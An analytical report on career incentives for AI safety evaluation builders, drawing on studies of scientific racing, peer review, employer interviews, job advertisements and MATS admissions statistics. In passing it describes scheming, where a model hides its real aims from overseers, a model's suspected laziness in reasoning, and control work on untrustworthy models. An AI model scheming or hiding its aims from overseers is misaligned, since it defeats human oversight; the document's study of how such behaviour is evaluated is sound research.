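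Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the gap in quality, even if important proteins are harder to solve. When Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. A gap of about half a standard deviation also remained when they compared projects by the same lab head, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose fashionable proteins. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

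Hill and Stein's best check uses structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about publishing, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the link between promise and poor quality, the link should be just as strong among these groups, but it was weaker. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project sounded. Scientists from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a more competitive project. Answers about an imaginary project are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but here the two are consistent.

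Losing a race hurts researchers less than this behaviour would suggest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though their work got less attention. Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work, at about $120,000 each time, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

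The biologists hurried even though their work received objective, public quality scores, because the larger reward went to whoever finished first. This suggests that making the quality of safety benchmarks easier to see would not be enough to get them built carefully.

### What judges see, and when

Researchers also need other people to approve their ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because organizers normally choose reviewers who suit the proposal, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score is due to a harsh reviewer or a weak idea.

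Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Boudreau and colleagues attribute both patterns to the limits of how people judge new ideas, and argue that reviewers protecting their own interests would have behaved differently. But the low scores may be justified. Highly novel projects may be more likely to fail, and experts may mark down familiar kinds of proposals because they can see the flaws more easily. Reviewers scored the proposals before anyone had done the research, so the scores don't show whether their judgments were correct.

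The result casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' model of peer review, in which careful reviewers accept exploratory papers more often than papers designed to please. If careful reviewers also mark down novel work, persuading employers to read more closely would help investigators less than the model implies. The people best able to understand an investigator's work might even judge it most harshly.

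Journals that use registered reports try to change reviewers' decisions by having them accept or reject a study based on its plan, before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers, but in only 44% of the registered reports.

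Scheel and colleagues think the gap plausibly reflects less selective publishing, fewer false positives, or both. However, authors choose the format themselves. They may prefer it for testing hypotheses they consider unlikely or for repeating results they doubt, and either would lower the rate of positive findings without any change in honesty. The gap is also smaller for looser advance commitments. Among psychology papers whose authors had registered any plan, 64% had positive results, compared with 79% of other papers. O’Mahony’s (2023) doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to match registered reports closely with ordinary papers because there was still relatively little evidence that the format worked as intended.

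Even if the format works, it suits benchmarks better than open-ended investigations. A benchmark builder can write down the tasks, scoring rule and models to test in advance, whereas an investigator has no complete plan for reviewers to approve. The researchers who studied Kimi K2 Thinking could have registered their experiment varying the number of errors, but only after they had read the model's reasoning and suspected laziness. A conference that accepted evaluations solely on their plans might therefore push people further towards benchmarks. It could avoid this by letting investigators explore first and then submit a plan for experiments to test their explanation.

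### Which findings carry over to evaluation teams

Studies of grant-seeking biologists and lemonade sellers may be relevant to evaluation builders, even though their situations differ. Evaluation builders mostly work in small teams, where colleagues can see how good they are without counting papers. Many earn high salaries, and many chose the work because they worry about AI.

The Stack Overflow result probably applies best to people who build evaluations. Programmers are also well paid, and those who answer strangers' questions for free presumably have some goodwill, yet they cut back on visible work after finding a job. The main difference is that answering questions is a spare-time activity, while a benchmark is often somebody's main project. Once a builder has a job, the employer has a large say in what they build. So a similar drop seems most likely in side projects and unpaid contributions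 to open-source evaluation tools, and less likely in salaried work.

An early cut-off also seems likely to affect safety researchers in the same direction as it affected players in the lemonade game, though mainly researchers in insecure positions. The more risk-averse players explored less, both under ordinary performance pay and under the cut-off. An experienced engineer who could return to a software job already has something like the 250-franc payment if an investigation fails, but a fellow with three months of funding and no job offer does not. High salaries may therefore help established staff keep investigating while doing nothing for the people trying to join them.

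HHMI's example is harder to copy in AI evaluation because its scientists took four or five years to outperform their peers. By then, the model that an evaluation builder set out to understand would be long out of date. Long-term funding could still help someone develop methods that work on many models. But the study offers little evidence about beginners, because HHMI didn't choose any.

Similar racing is likely wherever several teams want to publish the first test for the same newly noticed risk. The damage could be harder to undo than in biology, where a second team can still correct a rushed protein structure later. A company may release a model based on a rushed evaluation before anyone repeats it. But a slow evaluation can arrive too late to inform the release, which gives builders a reason to hurry that is unrelated to their careers, so fast work on an urgent risk is weak evidence that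 they were chasing credit.

The structural genomics groups differed from the others because their funder had given them a job in which journal papers mattered less. Their results don't prove that a sense of mission protects quality, since Hill and Stein didn't measure anyone's motives. If the different job explains the results, an evaluation team would gain more from an employer that values careful negative findings than from hiring people who care deeply about safety and then judging them by their publications.

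The choice that matters most here is between work that produces a score and work that produces an explanation, and none of these studies gave people that choice. A fellowship could test it fairly cheaply by guaranteeing a random half of its fellows six months of further funding, telling them at the start, and then comparing how many in each half built benchmarks and how many investigated a model.

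## What employers of evaluation builders say they look for

MATS, the fellowship where Aditya and Gerson did their investigations, has twice asked employers what they value in candidates. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) draws on 31 interviews that yams, Jones and colleagues held in the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. John Teichman held another 23 interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders.

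Both reports give the interviewers' overall impressions, mostly without counting how many employers held each view. MATS trains candidates and helps them find jobs, and both reports end by inviting donations, so MATS has an interest in finding that employers need the candidates it trains.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 report sorts researchers into three loose types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Connectors have original ideas that link theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough about research to be useful in it, but contribute most as managers and communicators.

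Safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. A Connector had usually founded the organisation to pursue one idea and had little need for someone with a different idea. Organisations with ten to thirty staff most wanted Amplifiers. In the discussion below the report, one of its writers recalled that many interviewees wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals within established lines of research to "a profusion of speculative new agendas".

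The demand for Iterators isn't specifically a demand for benchmark builders, because the types don't correspond to the difference between benchmarks and investigations. The researchers who studied Kimi K2 Thinking worked like Iterators, using each result to choose the next experiment. According to yams and colleagues, the large companies especially valued people who could run a series of experiments "without formalizing intermediate results", which sounds more like investigation than benchmark design. But the demand for Iterators probably does count against someone who needs to study a model's logs for two months before having anything to test.

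Interviews with existing employers may also understate the need for new ideas. One commenter compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. People with a new approach often start their own organisation, a role that employers don't advertise.

In late 2025, employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. They also found it hard to develop people's research taste, which MATS defines as the ability to pick promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. If the forecast is right, employers will care less about how many experiments a candidate can run and more about which ones they choose. Teichman's team had not formally checked how well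 the 2024 report had held up when a commenter asked about it.

### Counting papers and asking colleagues

Most of the 2024 interviewees who discussed how to recognise Connectors trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Iterators are much easier to spot, according to yams and colleagues. In their view, if two postdocs have spent the same time in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of the same quality is the better Iterator. Likewise, if two people get the same score on CodeSignal, a timed programming test, the faster one is stronger.

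The condition that the papers be equally good is the hardest part to check, because a stranger can count papers in a minute but has to read them to compare their quality. A published reply to the report objected that all three measures are easy to game. Some researchers build careers on getting their names onto as many papers as possible. One good paper can also take ten times as much work as another, and some sensible projects never lead to a paper. The coding test mostly rewards practice with a small set of patterns, and it overemphasises speed at the expense of code that other people can read and maintain. The critic still thought the measures were somewhat informative when an employer has a great many applicants. A response on MATS's behalf basically agreed, and added that the fellowship didn't want to rely too heavily on coding tests or publication counts.

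Counting outputs is particularly unfair to investigators. OpenAI searched for the cause of its models' goblin habit over five months and produced one public write-up. A team that published a small benchmark every month would have produced five publications in the same period.

Teichman's interviews suggest that employers rely mainly on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on hearing from a trusted colleague who has. Employers described a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, so employers look for people who need little supervision, and a bad hire takes up time they don't have. MATS calls a calibrated reference from a trusted colleague the dominant hiring signal, and "far richer evidence than credentials, interviews, or even publications". An ordinary academic reference helps much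 less because, in the report's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

This finding is the most important one for the claim about careers, and it rests on one interviewer's summary. It also suits MATS, which places fellows with well-known mentors for about three months. However, the same report includes the complaint that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show who can work independently, which reflects poorly on the programme. The reasoning also makes sense, because a supervisor can see things that an employer can't learn from a benchmark paper, such as whether the candidate had the idea, needed rescuing every week or ignored a strange result that would have delayed publication.

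For some jobs, neither kind of evidence helps an outside applicant much. The large AI companies separate safety research from the engineering that puts safety measures into products. MATS found that they fill the engineering jobs largely from their own staff, who already know the company's systems. Outsiders have a better chance at the research jobs. The report gives expertise in evaluating language models as an example of what might get a fellow considered for one.

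### What the advertisements ask for

Job advertisements show employers' stated criteria, which may be quite different from the ones they use to choose among applicants. The comparison below covers eleven advertisements from six employers, nearly all from August 2025 to September 2026. Seven come from the employers' own pages, and four, including all three from Google DeepMind, come from job sites that republish them. Eleven is too few for percentages to mean much, and there are few vacancies overall. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, four of which only invited expressions of interest.

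Most of the jobs involve building or running tests that produce scores. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* would lead work on a platform that tests models during training. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* would join a team that builds automated tests of whether a model is safe to release, and one example project in the posting cut evaluation time from days to minutes. METR (2026) was hiring mainly for a group that improves its existing evaluations and runs them on the latest models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would turn real incidents into "repeatable safety signals".

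Other jobs leave more room for investigation. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) includes building evaluations for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers, and studying individual cases of scheming in detail. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for its Model Transparency team, lists a new benchmark and experiments on why models become misaligned among the possible projects. The institute was also hiring for two red teams, which attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, in *Misuse Red Team* and *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The last three advertisements, all from Google DeepMind, are *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety* and *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*.

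| Evidence | Employers that ask for it |
| --- | --- |
| Publications | AI Security Institute (misuse): peer-reviewed papers at leading venues. As an extra: AI Security Institute (alignment), Anthropic (model evaluations), DeepMind (Gemini) |
| Other public work | AI Security Institute (transparency): papers, blog posts or other visible contributions. Google DeepMind (agents): a portfolio of code, papers or blog posts. As an extra: Anthropic (model evaluations), open-source benchmarks or frameworks |
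| Experience with evaluations | Anthropic (model evaluations): having built evaluation systems. Apollo Research: having done research related to evaluations. As an extra: Anthropic (release tests), AI Security Institute (transparency) |
| Skills tests | Apollo Research, METR's *Careers* page, AI Security Institute (transparency), AI Security Institute (misuse) |
| Work trial | METR |
| Judgement | Apollo Research: testing alternative explanations. AI Security Institute (transparency): research taste. DeepMind (Gemini): knowing what is worth testing. Google DeepMind (risk assessment): a general ability to assess future risks. OpenAI: "excellent judgment" |

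Only two of the seven advertisements on employers' own pages include public work among the main criteria. A third lists it as an extra, and the other four don't ask for publications. Anthropic doesn't require previous AI research for work on its release tests, and OpenAI welcomes people who have never worked on safety. The AI Security Institute wants papers from leading conferences for its misuse team, but tells candidates to treat its list of criteria as examples rather than requirements.

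Employers who want public work don't insist on benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts blog posts for its transparency team, so a good write-up of one model's strange behaviour should count. The tools that employers mention do favour benchmarks slightly. Four of the seven advertisements list experience with Inspect, AISI's evaluation toolkit, as useful. Researchers can use Inspect for investigations too, but building a working evaluation that anyone can run is a simple way for applicants to prove they know it. Apollo Research suggests building evaluations of agents in Inspect to prepare for its interviews.

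The requests for judgement, by contrast, favour investigations. Apollo Research wants people who can avoid overinterpreting a finding by thinking of other explanations and testing them, as the Kimi researchers did. The AI Security Institute wants people who can "poke holes in safety claims". A table of refusal rates gives an employer little evidence of either skill, while an investigation gives much more if someone on the hiring side reads it properly.

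Another, simpler reason for an employer to prefer people who have built benchmarks is that it needs more benchmarks. In August 2026, METR told applicants that it was increasing "the speed, reliability, and quantity" of its evaluations. Its best-known measure, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, was close to saturation, and staff were working on a replacement. Apollo Research wanted an engineer to run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks. Candidates who build benchmarks to get one of these jobs are practising the work they would be hired to do. Their career incentive to build scored tests comes from employers' demand for those tests and is not a separate source of bias.

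Employers also want evaluations that are harder to produce. METR's *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, an undated advertisement from when METR was called ARC Evals, lists tools for studying "harder-to-define" properties such as deception only under "someday/maybe". By 2026, METR had begun to measure what models tend to do and how well people can monitor them. One question in Anthropic's *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards* is how to build evaluations that reflect real use "rather than synthetic benchmarks".

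### Tests and trials

After an initial CV screen, employers mostly want to watch candidates work. METR uses some or all of a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, and pays candidates for the tasks and the trial where visa and other rules allow. Apollo Research uses a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews based on the job and a final interview with the chief executive. It deliberately avoids general coding puzzles. For technical jobs, the AI Security Institute uses one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews.

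In another 2026 advertisement, for researchers, METR said it judged candidates "primarily through work tests". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that references dominate. METR may be unusual, or a trusted reference may get someone into the tests or settle doubts after them without METR thinking of it as part of the evaluation. METR does value personal contacts as a way of finding people, and offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a suitable candidate for the role advertised in *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*. But a referral only brings a candidate to an employer's attention, without the assessment of ability that a calibrated reference provides.

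Work trials used to be longer, at least at some employers. *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI, describes a 90-minute programming test, two one-hour interviews and then a paid trial of one to two weeks. A general application form that METR posted in 2023 and still had online in June 2026 gives one to four weeks as the ideal length for a trial.

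Short tests reduce the need for a public portfolio, because a stranger can show the employer their ability directly. But the tests still favour work that produces quick results. In two and a half hours, a candidate can write code that runs and design a sensible experiment. Two days might be enough to find something odd in a model's logs, but probably not to work out what caused it. None of these tests can show whether someone will still ask good questions in the third month of an investigation that has found nothing. An employer that replaces publications with tests may therefore still select for much the same quick, checkable work.

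### Changes that hirers have proposed

Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted to watch candidates for longer than existing fellowships allow. Others wanted four-week trials used purely for hiring, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people. Candidates would produce less research in these shorter trials. The two suggestions serve different purposes, though MATS presents them as a paradox. A four-week trial could show whether someone fits into a team, while a longer one could show whether they can choose their own problems. Investigators probably need the longer kind. A four-week trial is also difficult for anyone who already has a job, so it could exclude some of the outsiders it was meant to help.

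The same report recommends structured testimonials, in which a mentor assesses each departing fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this would raise the reward for investigation, because a careful investigator would leave with evidence of qualities that a publication list doesn't show. But if every fellow needs a good testimonial to find work, mentors will be tempted to write good ones for everybody, and their praise could become as uninformative as the professors'. Employers could guard against this by comparing each mentor's past testimonials with how those fellows later performed, although this would take years and a fair number of hires.

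AI tools make the problem more urgent by making applications easy to write. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* ("Can the labour market still function in the age of AI?"; 冷眸, 2026) summarises a model of this by four researchers at Stanford and Cornell. In the model, employers rationally rely more on work experience as applications become less informative. People who would be good at the job but have no experience lose most, since the application was their only chance to show their ability. Employers also examine too few candidates, because they ignore what the candidate would gain from the job. In some cases they examine nobody, or only experienced candidates.

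The model's remedy is a cheap test between reading the application and fully assessing the candidate, which can give some of the rejected newcomers a chance again. Take-home tests at evaluation organisations could do this, if candidates can't hand them to an AI agent. The result is theoretical and depends on particular assumptions, and 冷眸 warns against using it to estimate real rejection rates. Employers are already reacting to the underlying problem. In its job advertisement for work on release tests, Anthropic asks people not to use AI assistants in their applications, even though it encourages staff to use them at work.

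Employers could also limit how many works they consider, so that producing many papers with AI brings little advantage. Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* reports that applicants for academic jobs in Europe often attach three papers for the committee to read, and use the full publication list only to show that they have enough experience. Every hiring committee Huiberts has sat on worked this way, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Where the rule applies, a fourth paper adds almost nothing to an application, so researchers concentrate on their best three. Committees have to enforce the rule, however. Huiberts recalls that some committee member was always still counting papers, and stopped when colleagues pointed to the institution's own commitments.

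Limiting evaluation builders to three pieces of submitted work would remove much of the penalty for working slowly, since someone who spent a year on two investigations would no longer look idle next to someone with six benchmarks. Interviewers could also test how well candidates understand their submissions. This would probably help investigators, who have to defend each step of their reasoning anyway, and it might expose a hasty benchmark if the interviewer asked why a high score should mean that a model is safe. However, academic committees can justify careful reading because they often fill jobs that last decades, while a small evaluation team with hundreds of applicants may not have the time. None of the seven advertisements on employers' own pages sets such a limit.

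Employers could start by changing their job listings. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges hiring committees in mathematics to state in their current listings which activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves, and to give those activities weight when hiring. An evaluation team could write in its next advertisement that it will read one investigation as seriously as a conference paper. Adding that line would take almost no effort, but candidates would believe it only once they saw the team hire investigators.

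### How far employers reward legible work

Employers do reward legible results, which supports the first step in the claim about careers, but less strongly than a candidate focused on their portfolio might assume. Papers, code and benchmarks matter most when an employer is choosing which unfamiliar candidates to interview. After that, performance in tests becomes important, and references seem to decide many offers, particularly for research jobs where supervision is scarce. No employer appears to have published how much weight it gave each kind of evidence in its hiring decisions, so the order of importance could differ from what interviewees and advertisements suggest.

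The stated criteria for public work also don't favour benchmarks over investigations, although an investigation takes longer to produce and to judge.

The pressure to build something visible should therefore vary a lot between candidates. Someone whose mentor is well known to employers can spend months on one strange behaviour and still get a strong recommendation, if the mentor values that kind of work. Someone without such a mentor has little to show except public output. The usual way to get a mentor is through a fellowship, but applicants face the same problem at that earlier stage, because a small staff has to choose among many strangers, partly by their scores on a timed coding test.

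## Application data from an AI safety fellowship

MATS has checked whether its admissions process picks the right people. Its 31 short analyses, compiled in May 2026 (MATS, 2026), compare applicants' scores and records with mentors' choices and, for earlier cohorts, with how fellows later did.

The analyses have no named author and are hosted outside MATS's own site. They almost certainly come from MATS staff, because they use confidential application records and credit one labelling step to "Sanyu". MATS lists Sanyu Rajakumar as the manager who runs its applications. The notes also refer to an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so a coding agent probably did part of the work. Some of the written takeaways contradict the tables next to them, and the tables are more likely to be right.

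### From 2,200 applicants to 120 offers

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and then scored the others' materials against a set of rubrics. Roughly the top 600 went on to the last stage, where they applied to "streams", which are small groups led by one or more mentors. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers. (The tables contain 791 last-stage applicants for experimental research alone, partly because MATS let some people in by other routes.)

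For experimental research, which attracted about three quarters of applicants, MATS combined the rubric scores into one number:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score is a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS multiplies the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is in a field adjacent to the chosen streams, and by 0.60 if the field is distant. Scores run from 0 to 4, so someone with top marks for research in a distant field loses 0.8 points from their overall score, which is more than the 0.6 points that perfect soft skills add.

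MATS measures how well a score predicts selection using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite had an AUC of 0.82 across all applicants for experimental research, but only 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. The first figure is high largely because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the last stage, and streams could rank only the applicants who reached it.

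A language model reading an application can take account of a paper or a code repository, but not of good judgement that produced no record. MATS advises applicants to focus on "building visible evidence of your skills", and suggests publications, blog posts and open-source projects. Like the job advertisements, this advice doesn't favour benchmarks over written investigations.

### The coding test

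Applicants to the three cohorts before summer 2026 took the same timed CodeSignal test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they were admitted and, for fellows, with a mark out of ten that averages mentors' ratings of their domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

For the ratings, MATS used a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same people agree. It is 1 if fellows with higher test scores always have higher ratings, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if scores and ratings are unrelated.

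| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted admission fairly well, as expected, since MATS used the scores in its selection and counted cheaters' scores as zero. But it didn't predict what mentors thought of the people who got in. MATS therefore recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

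Each cohort had only sixty or seventy people, so its correlation could be off by about 0.25 in either direction. The three cohorts together give a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.05.

### Whether a useful test could look useless

Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and this can hide a real relationship. If everyone who gets in has a high score, the remaining differences between them are small and other things decide who does well. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among admitted people divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among admitted people is

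r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 and admission halves the spread. The correlation among those admitted would then be (0.30 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.0225), or about 0.16.

The spread of MATS's scores probably shrank by much less than half. With an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, many admitted people must have scored lower than people MATS rejected. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, these AUCs imply that the spread fell by about a tenth, which would only reduce a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.27. That is well above what the three cohorts suggest, so range restriction on the test alone can't explain the result.

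Selecting on several traits at once has a stronger effect. Suppose mentors give everyone 5 points, plus 1 for being a good coder and 3 for being a good researcher. If half the applicants have each skill and the two skills are unrelated, good coders in the whole pool would average 7.5 and weak coders 6.5. Now suppose the fellowship admits everyone who has at least one of the skills. Good coders still average 7.5, but the remaining weak coders are all good researchers, so they average 8. Among those admitted, good coders therefore have lower ratings on average, even though coding skill raises each person's rating.

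The ratings give some sign that MATS sometimes admitted excellent programmers who cared less about AI safety. Test scores had almost no relationship with research execution (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 in the three cohorts), but a more negative one with commitment to the mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). However, good programmers in general may care less about AI safety, and data on admitted people can't distinguish the two explanations.

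The ratings may also be poor measures of performance. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors who like a fellow seem to give high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The marks are also close together. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that half of all fellows in cohort 9 scored between 6.75 and 8.25.

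Fellows also write a research plan, which reviewers grade. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and the mentors' ratings, which suggests that at least one of the two measures research ability poorly. It may be the grades, since they didn't predict later publications either. Whichever measure is worse, random error in the mentors' ratings would push their correlation with any test towards zero.

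The rest of the application did not predict the ratings much better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that all the features together explained 8% of the variation in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9, although the accompanying text gives a figure below 25% for every cohort. With so few fellows and several features, a model would explain roughly a tenth of the variation even if the ratings were random.

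There is a little evidence in favour of the coding test. In 2026, 14 applicants reached the last stage by a special route based on CodeSignal scores, and streams ranked five of them. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* notes that streams ranked none of the 14 applicants with the lowest composites among those who got through in the normal way. The test may therefore find people whose CVs understate their ability, although a ranking is still a prediction, not a measure of performance. Scores on a take-home task designed by Anthropic are closer to an independent check. Among the 87 applicants who did the task, their scores on it correlated at 0.15 with the coding test and 0.05 with the composite, and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

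The coding test probably doesn't strongly predict which admitted fellows will impress their mentors, though the evidence can't show how rejected low scorers would have done. But applicants' incentives depend on what gets them admitted, whether or not it predicts performance, and in three cohorts applicants with high coding scores were more likely to be admitted.

### Papers, research taste and referees

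Published work seems at first to be a better signal than the coding test. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application features predicted whether fellows published after the programme, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. In cohorts 8 and 9, the most useful feature was a reviewer's score for the applicant's publication record, and MATS recommended keeping that score.

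However, the AUCs were already 0.72 and 0.76 in cohorts 6 and 7, when MATS had no such score to include. MATS also tested each model on the same few dozen people it had used to fit it, which inflates the result. The fact that past publishing predicts future publishing is a weak reason to prefer published applicants, unless the fellowship's goal is papers. A programme that selects for publications will look successful if it then measures success by publications. Smaldino and McElreath simulated a similar process, in which a habit spreads because the people who have it get selected.

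The research-taste test is the closest to an investigator's work. Applicants read about a fictional AI research scenario, suggest hypotheses and decide which follow-up experiments matter most. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that this test predicted streams' choices about as well as the composite did among the same 393 people, with an AUC of 0.63 against 0.62. Streams ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them.

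The two scores had almost no correlation (0.03), so the taste test seems to measure something the rubrics don't. Adding it to the composite raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the improvement could, just barely, be due to chance. This cohort has no mentor ratings yet, so the taste test could have the same problem as the coding test. It is also vulnerable to AI, since the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the best honest group.

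MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others. For referees in academic AI, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. Part of the gap arises because applicants who dropped out early often never supplied a referee.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers only 86 people. In cohort 9, mentors rated fellows with a referee at a safety organisation slightly higher than those without one (7.65 against 7.31), though the gap is small enough to be chance. They rated fellows with a referee in academic AI lower than those without one (7.18 against 7.67). Once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores, having a safety referee did not help predict mentor ratings. MATS recorded where each referee worked but not what the referee wrote, so its data can't test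 the hiring managers' belief that a calibrated reference is the best evidence.

### How well anyone can judge a beginner

Medical schools have the same difficulty despite having far more data. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025), examines American programmes that train doctors for research careers, using a national dataset of 4,659 alumni and more detailed records on 593 graduates of two programmes. No applicant metric or combination of metrics, including grades and admission test scores, predicted how students performed, how much research they later did or what kind of workplace they joined.

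With samples this large, chance is a less plausible explanation than it is for MATS. Brass and colleagues also compared people in the top and bottom fifths on these metrics and still found no difference. All of them had been admitted, though, so this study also lacks data on rejected applicants. Where someone works is also a crude measure of success, because a graduate can hold a research job and produce little of value. At the two programmes with detailed records, even publications during the PhD didn't predict whether graduates ended up in research-oriented workplaces, which is perhaps the most relevant result for benchmark builders.

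In emergency medicine, *A Critical Disconnect* (Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues) similarly found that the factors hospitals use to select junior doctors did not correlate with how those doctors performed as interns.

Personal judgement doesn't obviously do better than metrics. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an essay by a researcher at the organisation that became METR, includes an exercise in which an anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 newcomers from past meetings and rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each had seemed then and how promising they seemed now. The average hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most of the scores were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The senior researcher reconstructed the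 first impressions from memory, and hindsight may have made them look more accurate than they were.

Beth Barnes, who ran METR's predecessor, recalls in the same essay feeling very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. Barnes wanted to know how fast candidates would improve, which is harder to judge than what they can already do. Their performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention Barnes had given them. An AI lab had itself once discussed firing Barnes, who went on to head one of the field's main evaluation groups.

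Employers who are this unsure may keep asking for visible work even if it tells them little, as Spence showed can happen.

### Streams that work on evaluations

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* separates the summer 2026 streams by subject. The largest groups were dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm; interpretability, which studies models' inner workings; and control and oversight, which develops ways to keep untrustworthy models from causing harm. For each group, MATS estimated how much every part of the composite contributed to an applicant's chance of a ranking:

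| | Capability evaluations | Interpretability | Control and oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 699 | 604 | 627 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 60 | 41 | 59 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Research skills | +0.10 | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.31 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | −0.11 | +1.16 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | −0.43 | +0.21 | +0.46 |

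A positive number means that applicants with more of the attribute were likelier to get a ranking, other things being equal. In interpretability, research skills one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 2.2. In capability evaluations they multiplied them by only 1.1. (The written takeaway has the control streams strongly disfavouring mathematics, but the table gives a small positive number.)

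A strong research record on paper helped people who wanted to build evaluations much less than it helped people who wanted to do interpretability. This is slight evidence against the idea that visible work decides who enters evaluation research. Mentors in evaluation streams may rely more on essays and interviews. Mentors may also look for different things across the 11 streams, which range from biological risk to cybersecurity, and pooling the streams would obscure any pattern. About half the applicants in each group lacked complete scores and are missing from the estimates. Most of those who remain had cleared a cut-off in which research skills counted for half, so range restriction applies here too.

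Fellows who are admitted also can't freely choose their projects. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a stream for building realistic benchmarks of defensive cybersecurity, in which mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. In the joint stream run by Anthropic, OpenAI and others, dozens of researchers pitch projects and fellows state their preferences. A fellow in such a stream may build a benchmark more because it fits the mentor's agenda than because it would help the fellow's next job application.

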